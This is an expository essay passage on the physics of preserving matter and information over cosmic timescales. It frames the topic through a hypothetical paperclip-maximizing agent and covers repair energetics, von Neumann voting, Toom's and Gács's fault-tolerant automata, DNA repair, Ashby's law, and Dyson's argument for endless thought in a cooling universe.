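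In iron, a displaced atom and the vacancy it leaves behind together hold about 6 electronvolts, or 10^-18 joules, around 500 times the floor. The cosmic ray supplied that energy, and the atom releases it as heat when it returns to its site. In principle, the repair therefore needs no outside work, since this heat more than satisfies the second law. The atom stays out of place only because an energy barrier blocks its return. A real tool that moved atoms one at a time would probably waste at least as much energy as the defect holds, so 10^-18 joules is a reasonable, if optimistic, guess at the energy it would use per atom.

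The agent can heat the whole clip instead of finding the displaced atom. Warming a gram of iron from near absolute zero to room temperature takes about 80 joules and lets many displaced atoms settle back into vacancies, although the carbon in steel holds some vacancies in place. If the clip has also lost its shape, the agent can melt and recast it, which takes about 1.3 kilojoules, or some 10^24 times the minimum for one atom. A careful agent would recover part of this energy by using each cooling clip to warm the next.

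| Repair | Energy in joules | Repairs per gram of hydrogen fuel |
|---|---|---|
| One atom, at the floor for 2.7 K | 2 × 10^-21 | 4 × 10^32 |
| One atom, at the energy of the defect | 10^-18 | 8 × 10^29 |
| The whole clip, by melting | 1,300 | 6 × 10^8 |

Melting the clip mends every defect at once. At today's rate of about a hundred displaced atoms a second, a tool that used 10^-18 joules to fix each one would take about 400 billion years to use the 1.3 kilojoules needed to melt the clip. The tungsten rods at Los Alamos suggest that an agent could leave the damage alone for longer than that, in which case melting would use less energy.

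### Keeping fuel in reserve

The last column of the table assumes that the agent fuses hydrogen all the way to iron. This releases about 0.9 percent of the hydrogen's mass as energy, or 8 × 10^11 joules per gram, some of which neutrinos carry off. Stopping at helium, as the Sun does, gives about four fifths as much.

Finished clips can't supply this energy. Iron nuclei have about the lowest mass per nucleon of any element, so neither fusing nor splitting them releases energy. An agent that turned all its hydrogen into clips would have used up its nuclear fuel. Its remaining option would be gravity. Gurses gives a yield of 5.7 percent of the mass for matter that spirals into a non-spinning black hole, so one clip could release enough energy to melt about four billion others. But the agent would need a suitable black hole within reach and a way to collect the energy.

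A hydrogen reserve for repairs could be very small. Over 10^13 years, today's cosmic-ray flux would displace each atom in a one-gram clip an average of about three times. Undoing that damage at 10^-18 joules per displacement would take about 30 kilojoules, the energy in about 40 billionths of a gram of hydrogen. Even if the repair machinery wasted 99.9 percent of its fuel, each clip would need a reserve of only 40 millionths of a gram. The machinery would probably take up far more material than the fuel.

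In these calculations, the minimum energy needed to correct a fault does not depend on intelligence, and neither does the minimum power that Horowitz and colleagues derived. An oven on a timer has the same minimum as a mind that studies every fault. Clever design can bring actual energy use closer to the minimum, but the agent could do that designing before the first clip needs repair. Whether an oven on a timer could do the job depends on what kinds of damage occur, which can't be determined from the energy requirements.

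## Can repair be done by a fixed rule, without a mind?

A fixed rule can keep a pattern intact for an extremely long time, even if the parts that carry out the rule fail at random. Mathematicians have proved this for idealized machines, and the number of spare copies needed grows very slowly with the time the pattern must last. The proofs assume that faults are rare and mostly unrelated. Clips and repair tools are also harder to maintain than stored bits, because a broken tool stays broken until something replaces it.

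### Order that needs no action

Cold iron has its lowest energy as a crystal, so the regular arrangement of its atoms lasts without any supply of work. A clip has more energy than a bead of the same iron because it has more surface. For a one-gram clip made of wire a millimetre thick, the difference in surface energy is a little under a thousandth of a joule. Bending the wire also stores some energy, because it leaves rows of atoms out of line. The clip's shape is metastable, meaning that it lasts only because the atoms almost never get over the energy barriers between clip and bead.

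An oven on a timer can therefore repair a clip's crystal structure but can't restore a lost shape. Without a mould, a melted clip becomes a bead. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) expressed the general point in terms of information in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*: "a system with a single stable state has a memory capacity 0". Restoring a clip takes a pattern, such as a mould or a stored description, and the pattern will also decay.

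### Voting among copies

In lectures published in 1956, von Neumann asked how a machine could work reliably if each of its parts sometimes failed. Suppose a stored bit has a probability p = 10^-3 of flipping in each interval. After s intervals without repair, the bit is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2p)^s. After 1,000 intervals that is 57 percent, not much better than a coin toss.

Now keep three copies, and at the end of each interval set all three to the value that most of them hold. The vote goes wrong only if at least two copies flipped in the same interval, which has a probability of

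3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 × 10^-6

The bit's average life rises from 1,000 intervals to more than 300,000. Resetting the outvoted copy matters as much as the vote, because wrong copies would otherwise accumulate until they were the majority.

Checking more often also helps. Halving the interval between checks halves p, which makes each vote a quarter as likely to fail. There are then twice as many votes, so the chance of a failure in a given year falls by half.

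The example assumes that the voter never fails. If each copy is wrong with probability η and the voter itself errs with probability ε, von Neumann showed that the result is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If each voter errs with probability ε, repeated voting brings the memory's error rate down to about ε + 3ε², as long as ε is below 1/6. Above 1/6, the error rate drifts towards 1/2 however many times the machine votes. An answer delivered by a single voter can never be more reliable than that voter.

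His solution was to carry each bit on a bundle of many wires, so that no message depends on a single part. The bundle counts as 1 if at least 93 percent of the wires carry a 1, and as 0 if at most 7 percent do. After each operation, the machine shuffles the wires and sends them through many small voters in parallel. The shuffle keeps errors with the same source out of the same vote. If each part fails once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 wires gives a wrong or unclear result about 3 percent of the time, a bundle of 10,000 once in several billion operations, and a bundle of 20,000 about once in 10^18.

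This was impractical with the vacuum tubes of 1952. A computer with 2,500 tubes would have needed 14,000 wires in each bundle to run for eight hours between errors. But with bundles a quarter larger, it would have been 1,600 times as reliable.

### The price of a longer life

The three-copy example shows the same steep improvement. The table assumes that p includes voter errors and that each copy has its own voter, so one bad voter spoils only one copy.

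| Copies | Chance that a vote fails | Average life in intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-3 | 10^3 |
| 3 | 3 × 10^-6 | 3 × 10^5 |
| 5 | 10^-8 | 10^8 |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10^-11 | 3 × 10^10 |
| 45 | 4 × 10^-57 | 2 × 10^56 |
| 87 | 1.3 × 10^-107 | 8 × 10^106 |

With n copies, the chance of failure is at most about (4p)^(n/2). To survive T intervals with a total risk of δ, the agent therefore needs roughly

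n = 2 ln(T/δ) / ln(1/4p)

The number of copies needed grows only logarithmically with time. Surviving 10^50 intervals with a risk of one in a million takes 45 copies, and surviving 10^100 at the same risk takes 87. Von Neumann surmised that his bundles would follow the same law, with about 500 wires for each unit of ln(T/δ).

A few hundred bits would describe the shape of a clip, and all clips could share the description. The instructions for the repair machines would be much longer. If they run to 10^12 bits and every bit has to survive 10^100 intervals, 97 copies are needed. Even at a million atoms per bit, the archive would weigh about a hundredth of a gram.

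No finite number of copies guarantees survival, because all of them could fail in the same interval. Peter Gács, in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, points out that every finite machine with noisy parts eventually loses all information about its initial state. To have a chance of lasting forever, the agent would have to keep adding copies. If the chance of failure in interval t fell as 1/t², the total risk from some late date onwards would stay small, and the agent would need about 0.72 ln t copies, or 167 by interval 10^100. This growth is slow but never ends, and the cosmic horizon limits the supply of matter.

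A falling fault rate could help in the same way, since the forgetting is inevitable only if the rate stays above some fixed level. Cosmic rays will become rarer and the sky colder, but tunnelling and faint radiation from the horizon would keep the rate above zero.

This matters little if protons decay. If their average lifetime is 2.4 × 10^34 years, even the largest stock of clips would be gone within about 3 × 10^36 years. Keeping 35 copies of a bit and checking them once a year would preserve it that long, with less than a one-in-a-million risk of losing it.

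### Toom's rule

A voter that reads 87 copies is larger than one that reads three, with more parts to fail and longer wires. It would be better if each part depended only on its neighbours. Mathematicians study such systems as cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update at once, each applying the same rule to the states of nearby cells. In a noisy automaton, every cell has some chance of ending up in the wrong state at each step.

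The obvious rule is for each cell to take the majority value among itself and its nearest neighbours. This fails when the cells form a single row. Noise eventually produces a run of about ten wrong cells, and the rule can't remove it, because the cell at each end is wrong and has one wrong neighbour, which gives the wrong value a two-to-one majority. The ends of the run then move at random, and new runs appear before the old ones disappear.

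When each cell on a square grid takes the majority value among itself and its four neighbours, a square island of wrong cells doesn't shrink without noise, because even a corner cell is part of a majority of three out of five. Noise that favours neither value erodes the island in a time proportional to the square of its width. But if the noise even slightly favours the wrong value, a large island grows.

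Andrei Toom, a mathematician in Moscow, found a better rule in the 1970s. Each cell takes the majority value of itself, its neighbour to the north and its neighbour to the east. A wrong cell at the north-eastern corner of an island has correct neighbours on both of those sides, so the vote corrects it. If the island is enclosed in a right-angled triangle whose sloping side faces north-east, that side moves in by one cell at every step, so an island 100 cells wide disappears in about 100 steps. Weak noise slows this process but doesn't stop it, even if the noise always pushes cells towards the wrong value.

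Toom proved that if the noise is weak enough, an infinite grid following this rule permanently preserves information about whether it started with all 0s or all 1s. The exact assumption, given by Gács (2023) in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, is that for any k updates chosen in advance, the chance that all of them go wrong is at most ε^k. Independent faults with probability ε satisfy this, but faults may also be somewhat correlated and more common in some places than in others.

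The proofs hold only at noise levels far below what the rule seems to tolerate. *Subcritical bootstrap percolation via Toom contours* (2022) proved stability up to about three faults per million updates, and *Peierls bounds from random Toom contours* (2025) raised this to one fault per 12,000 updates. Simulations put the real limit at about 5 percent of updates.

A finite grid eventually fails, when noise flips most of it, but its lifetime grows exponentially with its width. The number of cells needed therefore grows with the square of the logarithm of the required lifetime. To square the lifetime, the agent has to double the width, which takes four times as many cells, whereas a vote among all the copies would need only twice as many.

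### Why this takes energy

A magnet can also store a bit without a power supply. In the Ising model, the standard simplified magnet, each cell of a grid points up or down and has less energy when it points the same way as its neighbours. A flat magnet of this kind stays mostly up if it is cold and starts mostly up.

But this works only if nothing favours down. In even a very weak magnetic field pointing down, an island of down cells lowers the magnet's energy in proportion to the island's area, while its boundary raises the energy in proportion to the boundary's length. Islands below a certain size shrink and larger ones take over, so the up state is only metastable. Making the magnet larger doesn't make the up state last longer, because a larger magnet has more places where an island big enough to take over can start. In *Resolution of Toom's rule paradox*, Charles Bennett gives the waiting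 time for such an island. In two dimensions it is roughly e^(c/s), where s is the strength of the bias and c is a constant, so halving the bias squares the wait.

In 1985, Bennett and the physicist Geoff Grinstein explained why Toom's rule escapes this. *Generic phase coexistence in the totally asymmetric kinetic Ising model* (Godrèche and Luck, 2017) summarizes the argument. When a system's small-scale motions are reversible, a flat boundary between up and down stays where it is on average, and a curved one moves only because of surface tension. Surface tension is weaker for larger islands, so any steady bias overpowers it once an island is large enough. Under Toom's rule, a boundary moves at a steady speed that depends on which way it faces. A weak bias changes that speed slightly but doesn't reverse the motion, so large islands of either kind still vanish.

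The rule can make repairs only because it is irreversible. Like an AND gate, it discards information about its inputs, so the cells have to release heat. A memory that gives off no heat can last indefinitely only if the noise is exactly balanced.

Noise tends to push a clip out of shape, since a bead has less energy and dust is far more disordered. Like a magnet in an unfavourable field, a clip left alone may last an enormously long time, but the agent can't lengthen its life by making more clips like it. But with a supply of free energy, spare copies lengthen the pattern's life exponentially.

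### Protecting a whole computer

Toom's rule preserves one bit, but repair machines must also carry out instructions. In 1988, Gács and John Reif showed how to protect an entire computation. They started with a row of cells that works as a general-purpose computer and replaced each cell with a flat sheet of identical copies, so that the row became a three-dimensional block. At each step, every sheet applies Toom's rule to correct its copies, and then each line running through the sheets carries out one step of the original computation.

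The construction can protect any program, including a mind, but it repairs errors by the same vote everywhere. In a computation of S cells and T steps, the number of copies of each cell grows as the square of log(ST).

Gács (2021), in *A new version of Toom's proof*, gives explicit limits. With infinitely wide sheets and a fault rate ε below about 3 × 10^-13 per cell per step, the chance that any given cell is wrong never rises above 96ε. Sheets m cells wide add a further risk of at most

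tN × 48m² × (1,152 ε^(1/12))^m

after t steps with N sheets. This falls exponentially as the sheets get wider, but only if the quantity in brackets is less than 1, which requires a fault rate below about 10^-37. No ordinary machine is that good. The limit comes from the method of proof, which counts possible chains of faults very generously, and real blocks could probably tolerate much more.

Heat is a more practical problem. Gács notes that every cell in the block corrects errors all the time, so each one needs its own route for getting rid of heat. A cube ten times as wide produces 1,000 times as much heat but has only 100 times the surface to release it. A finite computation needs a long, thin bar rather than a cube, which gives it more surface for its volume, and an agent in no hurry could run it slowly to give the heat more time to escape.

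The block also needs all its cells to update at the same moment. Gács's later automaton doesn't, and it works in a single row. A row is the hardest case because the neighbours of a cell at the edge of an island don't indicate which side is wrong. Gács solved this by grouping cells into colonies, in which each cell stores its own address. Together, the cells of a colony simulate one cell of a second automaton, which fails less often because the colony corrects isolated faults. The second automaton's cells also form colonies and simulate a third, and so on, so a burst of faults too large for one level to correct is a single fault at a higher level.

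This organization exists only as data in the cells, so noise damages it too. A cell whose address conflicts with those of its neighbours erases itself, and the neighbours later rebuild it. Noise can also create a false colony that is internally consistent, and the rule must process it like a real one until the higher levels remove it. Gács compares such damage to viruses and cancer. To keep noise from altering the repair program, he built the program into the rule that every cell follows.

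The theorem proves that Gacs' automaton is stable only against noise below some small level, although *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (2024) describes it as stable against any amount. *Fixed Point Constructions in Tilings and Cellular Automata* (2021) gives each cell an "extremely small but positive probability" of an error. A finite row of N cells that stores a large amount of data is guaranteed to last about (1/ε)^h steps, where h is N^(c/log log N) and c is a constant. This lifetime grows faster than any power of N.

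The automaton works without anything resembling thought, by following a rule fixed before it starts. The rule is very complicated, and the proof takes more than a hundred pages.

### Repair in living cells

Living cells are the best evidence that fixed rules can maintain matter as well as data. When a bacterium copies its DNA, the copying enzyme adds a wrong letter about once in 100,000. The same enzyme checks the fit of each new letter and removes most of the wrong ones, which lowers the error rate about a hundredfold. Other proteins then repair mismatched pairs in the new DNA, leaving at most about one error per billion letters. Each of these molecules uses chemical fuel and reacts only to the shape of the molecule it touches, without learning anything or having a model of the cell.

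A majority vote can't resolve a mismatched pair in DNA, because there are only two copies. The bacterium *E. coli* uses chemical tags instead. The old strand carries them and the new one doesn't yet, so the repair proteins correct the untagged strand to match the tagged one. If they miss the mismatch before the new strand gets its own tags, the error can become permanent, and every later repair will preserve it.

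The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* can recover after radiation has broken its DNA into hundreds of pieces. It carries several copies of its DNA, which break in different places, so the pieces overlap and can be matched up in the right order. This repair works only if enough of the bacterium's repair proteins survive the radiation.

Some genes have stayed recognizable for more than three billion years, but not through repair alone. Natural selection removes many of the errors that repair misses, but it favours whatever survives best, which may not be the original. An agent that wanted its clips and instructions to stay exactly the same would have to compare them with good copies instead.

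### Can the agent's instructions last forever?

In the online exchange about whether a maximizer's goals would mutate, the participant who expected drift argued that a maximizer spread over great distances would have to let its parts act on their own, because messages between them take so long. Over eons, the parts would change. Others answered that backups and checksums could preserve the original goals to the end of time. They said the agent's values could then change only through bad decisions, which it would work hard to avoid.

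A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the number. If the checksum is 256 bits long, a randomly damaged file has about a 10^-77 chance of still matching it. Checksums are better than voting because one good copy is enough to restore all the others. Suppose each copy of the instructions has a 10^-3 chance of damage per interval. Three copies with a checksum fail only if all three are damaged at once, which has a probability of 10^-9, compared with 3 × 10^-6 for voting. Surviving 10^100 intervals at the earlier level of risk would take 36 copies instead of 87, although the checksum would have to be longer than 256 bits, and the agent would have to protect it too.

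Another participant objected that the agent might never have studied cryptography, if making paperclips had always seemed more urgent. A third answered that it wouldn't need to, because cryptographic checksums protect against an enemy who alters files on purpose, while random damage requires only ordinary error-correcting codes. It is hard to build an advanced computer without such codes, and scribes were checking copied texts for errors long before computers existed.

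The defenders of error correction have the stronger argument. The claim that a finite number of copies would last "to the end of time" is too strong, but their expected life can easily exceed that of the matter they are made from. Distance isn't a serious obstacle, because a billion isolated groups of galaxies, each with its own archive, would need only about eight more copies per archive to keep the total risk the same.

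However, an exact copy of the instructions is useful only if the machine that reads it still works as it did, because a worn circuit could misread it. The agent would also have to test its machines, for instance by giving several of them the same problem and replacing any whose answer differed from the rest.

### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations depend on copies failing more or less separately. Suppose each interval also carries a 10^-9 chance that one event destroys every copy. Going from three copies to five still helps a lot, but beyond seven, nearly all the remaining risk comes from that shared event, and even a million copies would last only about a billion intervals on average. Toom's theorem has the same weakness. It applies only if the probability of errors striking any million chosen cells at once is at most ε^1,000,000, and a nearby supernova is far more likely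 than that.

Copies can also share a design flaw, however far apart they are. Von Neumann called his own assumption of a constant, independent fault rate unrealistic, because a part's chance of failure could depend on its inputs, history and surroundings.

Damage can exceed what the design allows. If more than half the copies are wrong, a majority vote overwrites the correct ones and then preserves the error. A checksum would reveal the error, but fixing it would still require a good copy.

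A rule can also miss damage that it doesn't test for. For example, a machine might measure the shape of each clip and recast any that are bent. If protons decay, some of the iron will slowly turn into chromium and titanium, but the clips will still pass the test as long as their shape is right. Whether that counts as a fault depends on the agent's definition of a paperclip. If the definition requires iron, a machine that only measures shape can't check whether a clip meets it.

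The hardest problem is damage to the repair machinery. Gács assumes that faults are transient, meaning they change a cell's state but not the rule it follows, so a cell with a wrong bit still applies the rule correctly at the next step. A broken arm is a permanent fault, because the machine can no longer carry out its rule. Gács (1986) suggests that methods developed for transient faults will carry over to permanent ones. For that to work, neighbouring machines would have to dismantle the broken one and build a replacement. If they did so before many more machines broke, the fault would be only temporary for the grid as a whole.

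Von Neumann also designed a cellular automaton that builds copies of itself, so a fixed rule is enough for self-copying in principle. But the theorems about noise apply to ideal grids whose cells never wear out, and nobody has proved a similar result for machines made of steel. Bacteria show that matter can rebuild all its own parts by fixed chemical rules, at least when natural selection removes the failures. Timers need spare parts too, and Krauss and Starkman argue against Dyson's plan for hibernation on the grounds that the alarm clock would fail.

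### How much does a repairer have to distinguish?

The law of requisite variety, published in 1956 by W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control, gives a minimum for how elaborate a controller must be. It starts from a table in which each row is a disturbance, each column is a response, and each entry is the outcome. If no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, a controller with R responses to D disturbances can't reduce the number of different outcomes below D/R. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, at least 4 outcomes will occur. To hold an object to a single outcome, the controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances, and it must be able to tell the disturbances apart.

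The law counts only differences that call for different responses, so it allows for a simple repairer. A clip with one displaced atom can be damaged in 10^22 different ways, but an oven can treat them all alike, because melting the clip and casting it in a mould gives the same result whichever atom was out of place. The information about which atom had moved leaves with the heat. Thick wire further reduces the number of differences that count, since a disturbance too weak to change the clip's shape needs no response.

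A repairer may therefore need only a few different responses. It might recast a worn clip, separate clips that have touched, push back a cloud that is contracting, replace a broken machine, restore a damaged file, or do nothing. Choosing among six responses takes less than three bits. Even herding could follow a fixed rule like a thermostat's, pushing the cloud outwards whenever it became denser than a set limit. The sensors and tools would be far more complicated than the choice of response.

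In a cold, empty universe, this list is short. There is no weather, and after the last supernovae there are few energetic particles. Most importantly, nothing evolves to get around the repairs. An animal's immune system has to keep producing new responses because its parasites keep changing, but cosmic rays don't adapt to shielding. A converted universe would lose this advantage if some of its machines began to copy themselves with errors, or if a rival appeared.

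Long times make a fixed rule less reliable, because an event too rare to matter in a billion years may be almost certain in 10^30 years. A fixed rule can handle rare hazards as well as common ones, but only if it includes responses that work against them. The agent would have to work out those responses before it stopped thinking, using whatever physics it knew by then. The agent could not prove that its list of hazards was complete, and whether that doubt would justify keeping a mind running depends on how much energy the mind would use.

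## How did Dyson argue that thinking could go on forever?

Thinking uses energy, and any civilization has only a finite supply. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that a finite supply could sustain an infinite amount of thought, provided the mind became colder and slower as the universe cooled. The argument began as lectures at New York University in 1978. Two decades later, in the abstract of a NASA Goddard talk titled *Life in the Universe*, Dyson called it "unbridled speculation", but readers can check the calculation behind each step.

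### What he assumed

Dyson considered an open universe, which expands forever while gravity slows the expansion. His model had no dark energy, because nobody had evidence for it in 1979, so this universe has no permanent horizon and no lowest temperature. Its background radiation cools towards absolute zero, and the number of visible galaxies grows as the square of time.

He also assumed that the laws of physics are already known and never change. As evidence that they don't change, he cited a natural nuclear reactor that ran in a uranium deposit in Gabon about two billion years ago. The samarium left in the ore shows that nuclear and electrical forces have changed by at most a few parts in 10^18 per year. He had no such evidence for his assumption that protons are stable.

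Dyson's most debatable assumption is that consciousness depends only on how matter is organized. He adopted this as a working hypothesis and put the choice down to optimism. If consciousness instead depends on particular matter, such as flesh and blood, it will always need warmth, liquid water and a steady supply of power, and a galaxy's free energy will eventually run out. Under Dyson's assumption, a mind could move into a body better suited to the cold, such as the one in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*, where a cloud of dust grains thinks by sending electromagnetic signals between its parts.

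### The scaling hypothesis

Suppose someone copies a creature, state by state, into a body where every energy is half as large, and puts the copy in surroundings half as warm. Dyson's biological scaling hypothesis is that the copy would be alive and have exactly the same experiences, but at half the speed. As a formula, it is

H_c = λUHU⁻¹

H is the creature's Hamiltonian, the mathematical object that determines its possible energies and how it changes over time. U translates the creature's states into those of the copy, which may be made of quite different material. Energy, temperature and speed all change by the factor λ, which is ½ in this example.

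Quantum mechanics makes the link between energy and speed plausible. Freese and Kinney explain in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* that a system with about kT of available energy needs a time of at least ħ/kT to change from one state to another. Halving the temperature doubles this minimum time.

The cold has an advantage too. In a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *Survival in an older and colder universe*, Dyson said that life depends on the ratio of signal to noise, not on absolute amounts of energy. Heat produces less noise in a cold place, so a weaker signal can be detected.

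Dyson's hypothesis compares a series of different bodies, each built for its own temperature. Cooling an existing animal, such as a snake, would not let it live forever. Its metabolism would slow exponentially, because its chemistry suits only a narrow range of temperatures. Carbon bonds can't have a millionth of their usual energy, so the colder bodies would need something other than ordinary chemistry. Dyson acknowledged that no experiment could yet test the hypothesis.

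### The energy in a moment of thought

If speed is proportional to temperature, clock time is a poor measure of how much a mind experiences. Dyson replaced it with subjective time,

u = f ∫ T dt

where T is the mind's temperature and f is 1/(300 kelvin-seconds). A mind at 300 kelvin, about human body temperature, then has one moment of consciousness per second. At 3 kelvin, it has one every 100 seconds.

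Dyson described a mind's complexity by a number Q, the entropy it produces per moment. A person gives off about 200 watts at 300 kelvin, or about 10^23 bits per second, so Q is about 10^23 for one person and about 10^33 for all of humanity. Krauss and Starkman point out that much of a person's entropy has nothing to do with thinking, so a more efficient mind might have a smaller Q.

Getting rid of each bit of entropy takes energy in proportion to T, as with Landauer's principle, and the number of moments per second is also proportional to T. The power a mind needs is therefore

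P = kfQT²

At half the temperature, a mind thinks half as fast on a quarter of the power, so each moment of thought takes half the energy. Cooling could therefore make a finite store of energy last. If temperature falls as 1/t^α, where t is time, subjective time grows without limit as long as α is no more than 1, and the total energy used stays finite as long as α is more than ½. Any α that meets both conditions would seem to allow endless thought.

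### Why slowing down is not enough

The mind also has to get rid of its heat. In empty space it can only do this by radiating, and Dyson proved that a radiator with a given number of electrons has a maximum power output proportional to the cube of its temperature.

Dyson's limit has T³ where the usual law for a hot surface has T⁴. The usual law describes an opaque body, where radiation from the inside can't escape directly. Dyson's limit applies to the best possible radiator, spread so thinly that light from every electron escapes.

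Halving the temperature cuts the heat a mind produces to a quarter, but the heat it can radiate to an eighth. At some temperature the two are equal, and a mind running continuously below that temperature would warm up again. This minimum temperature is proportional to Q/N, where N is the number of electrons in the radiator. Dyson gave it as 10^-12 kelvin times Q/N, and both later papers repeat the figure, but his formula gives about 0.007 kelvin times Q/N.

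For humanity, Dyson took N to be 10^42, the number of electrons in Earth's living things and their surroundings. The minimum temperature is then 7 × 10^-12 kelvin, instead of the 10^-21 kelvin that his published figure implies. At that temperature, a society as complex as ours would experience one moment every 1.3 million years and use about 2 × 10^-15 watts. The energy the Sun now emits in a year would sustain that society for about 10^41 years before running out.

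A bigger radiator would lower the minimum, but N can't grow forever because the supply of matter is finite. Reducing Q would also lower the minimum, but it would require a simpler society, and Dyson expected Q/N to rise as societies became more sophisticated.

### Hibernation

Dyson's solution was to let the mind sleep while its radiator kept working. During active periods, the mind is in contact with the radiator, at temperature T. When it sleeps, the mind becomes much colder and uses almost no energy, while the radiator stays at T and continues to release the stored heat.

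If the mind is awake for a fraction g of the time, its subjective time and average power are

u = f ∫ gT dt and P = kfQgT²

The radiator now has to handle only the average, so the minimum temperature falls in proportion to g. Dyson let g fall in step with temperature:

g = T/T₀ = (t/t₀)^−α

Here T₀ is the temperature at the start, t₀ is the age of the universe at the start, and α sets how quickly the mind cools. The average heat produced now falls as T³, as fast as the radiator's limit does. A society that can get rid of its heat at the start can therefore do so at every later time. The mistake in the minimum temperature doesn't affect this result, because a society that starts at 300 kelvin is far above either value.

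### Why the exponent lies between 1/3 and 1/2

Subjective time depends on g × T, which falls as t^−2α, while energy use depends on g × T², which falls as t^−3α. The sum of t^−p over all future time is infinite if p is 1 or less and finite if p is more than 1. Endless thought therefore requires 2α to be at most 1, and a finite energy bill requires 3α to be more than 1. Together these give

1/3 < α ≤ 1/2

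(Dyson left out ½ itself, where subjective time still grows without limit, but only as the logarithm of t.)

A society that cools too slowly runs out of fuel. With α = ¼, the energy it needs grows without limit, as t^(1/4). One that cools too quickly has fuel left over but can have only a finite amount of experience. With α = 2/3, its entire future would contain only as much experience as staying awake at 300 kelvin for three times the age of the universe when the cooling began.

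Dyson chose α = 3/8, which lies between the two limits. Subjective time then grows as t^(1/4), and average power falls as t^(−9/8). The table follows this schedule from a starting age of 10^10 years.

| Age of universe in years | Temperature | Share of time awake | Average wait per moment | Moments since the start | Energy still unspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 300 K | All | 1 second | 0 | 100% |
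| 10^18 | 0.3 K | 1 in 1,000 | 12 days | 10^20 | 10% |
| 10^26 | 3 × 10^-4 K | 1 in a million | 30,000 years | 10^22 | 1% |
| 10^34 | 3 × 10^-7 K | 1 in a billion | 30 billion years | 10^24 | 0.1% |

Each row has a tenth as much energy left as the one before, so the energy never reaches zero. From the third row on, each row also has about a hundred times as many moments as the one before.

The total energy equals what the society would use if it stayed awake at 300 kelvin for eight times the universe's age at the start. For a society as complex as humanity, Dyson put it at 6 × 10^37 ergs, or 6 × 10^30 joules. He compared this with the Sun's output over eight hours, but at the International Astronomical Union's standard value of 3.828 × 10^26 watts (IAU, 2015), the Sun emits that much in a little under four and a half hours. He estimated that a galaxy could support a society 10^24 times as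 complex as ours forever.

A smaller exponent α makes subjective time grow faster but requires more energy. The total energy needed is proportional to 1/(3α − 1). With α = 0.35, the society would need two and a half times as much energy as with 3/8, but its subjective time would grow faster, as t^0.3. With α = ½, it would need only a quarter as much energy as with 3/8, but new moments of experience would become extremely rare.

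The mind also has to stay warmer than the sky, since it can't radiate heat into something warmer than itself. Freese and Kinney note that the background radiation cools as t^(−2/3) in a universe dominated by matter, and in Dyson's emptier universe it eventually cools as 1/t. Both are faster than the mind's cooling rate of t^(−3/8), so the sky stays colder than the mind. Constant dark energy would eventually prevent this by holding the sky at about 10^-30 kelvin, a temperature the mind would reach on Dyson's schedule when the universe was about 10^96 years old.

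The same formulas rule out fitting an infinite number of thoughts into the time left in a collapsing universe, even though a mind could think faster and faster as the sky heats up. If the mind stayed close to the temperature of the sky, it would need infinite energy for a finite number of moments. A hotter mind would still need infinite energy, and a cooler one would still have only finite experience.

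### A memory that keeps growing

Dyson found immortality with a finite memory "highly unsatisfactory" because the mind would eventually have to erase memories of its own origins to make room for new ones. A digital memory made from a fixed number of atoms has a fixed capacity, so it can't solve this problem.

Dyson proposed an analog memory, which stores information in a quantity that varies continuously. His example was the angle between two stars. He argued that as the universe expands and the stars recede, observers can measure the angle to more and more digits, so the same two stars can hold more information. The capacity grows as the logarithm of time. He suggested that atomic frequencies might work similarly. He didn't explain how anyone would write a memory into the position of a star.

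If the precision of an angle grows in proportion to time, the angle can store one more bit each time the age of the universe doubles. This logarithmic growth is very slow, adding only about 300 bits between 10^10 and 10^100 years. A civilization could use a great many angles, but its experience would still grow much faster than its memory, because each doubling of the universe's age adds 19 percent to subjective time. Its total memory would keep growing, but it would remember a shrinking share of its past.

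In *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson (2001) gave a version of the argument that uses Hoyle's cloud. Electric and gravitational energies fall with distance, so the cloud has to expand as it cools. The number of quantum states available to each grain then rises as the 3/2 power of the cloud's size. Every time the cloud doubles in width, each grain can store another one and a half bits, without any new matter. By then he thought the dispute with Krauss and Starkman depended entirely on whether life is analog or digital.

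Noyes and Lindesay argue in *Scientific Eschatology* that the essential condition for endless thought is that the system's entropy has no upper limit. A finite amount of energy can meet this condition if it spreads through an ever larger volume, but a region inside a permanent horizon can't, because its entropy, and therefore the information it can hold, is finite. Freese and Kinney conclude that even if life could continue forever in an accelerating universe, no individual could, since a finite system can store only a finite number of memories.

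Dyson also wanted distant societies to stay in touch, so that each would always have something new to learn. He calculated that two societies could exchange an unlimited amount of information by radio using a finite amount of energy. With a kilogram of electrons at each end, the energy needed for moderate distances is about 10^9 watt-years, roughly what a large power station produces in a year. A repair method discovered in one galaxy could eventually reach the others in the universe Dyson assumed, but not in one with constant dark energy.

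### Who repairs the mind?

Dyson said he hadn't designed any of this. He didn't know whether anything at very low temperatures could do the work of a nerve, a muscle or an eye. His energy total covers only the heat a mind gives off as it thinks. It assumes that the body, the radiator and whatever wakes the mind will last forever or be repaired without using any energy.

His own physics makes this hard to accept. Tunnelling moves each iron atom about once in 10^65 years, and it doesn't slow down when the mind does, so the number of faults per moment of thought keeps rising.

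A rough calculation shows how this affects the energy total. If the society's 10^42 electrons belonged to iron atoms, an atom somewhere in the society would move about every 3 × 10^24 years. If a tool used 10^-18 joules to put each one back, then after about 10^73 years repairs would have used as much energy as all the society's thinking, past and future. The energy used for repairs would keep growing after that.

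Better tools could postpone this but not prevent it. Even at the thermodynamic minimum, each repair takes energy proportional to the temperature at which its heat is released. If that temperature fell as t^(−3/8) and faults continued at a constant rate, the total energy used would grow as t^(5/8). Releasing the heat at the temperature of the sky would slow the growth, but in Dyson's universe the total would still rise as log t. The total could stay finite only if faults became rarer as well as taking less energy to correct.

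The mind would also be poorly suited to doing the repairs. By 10^34 years, it would experience one moment every 30 billion years on average, so any damage that needed attention sooner would have to wait. Something else, probably a machine following a fixed rule, would have to check the hardware while the mind slept, and Dyson's total includes no energy to run it.

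## Why do Krauss and Starkman say that thinking must end?

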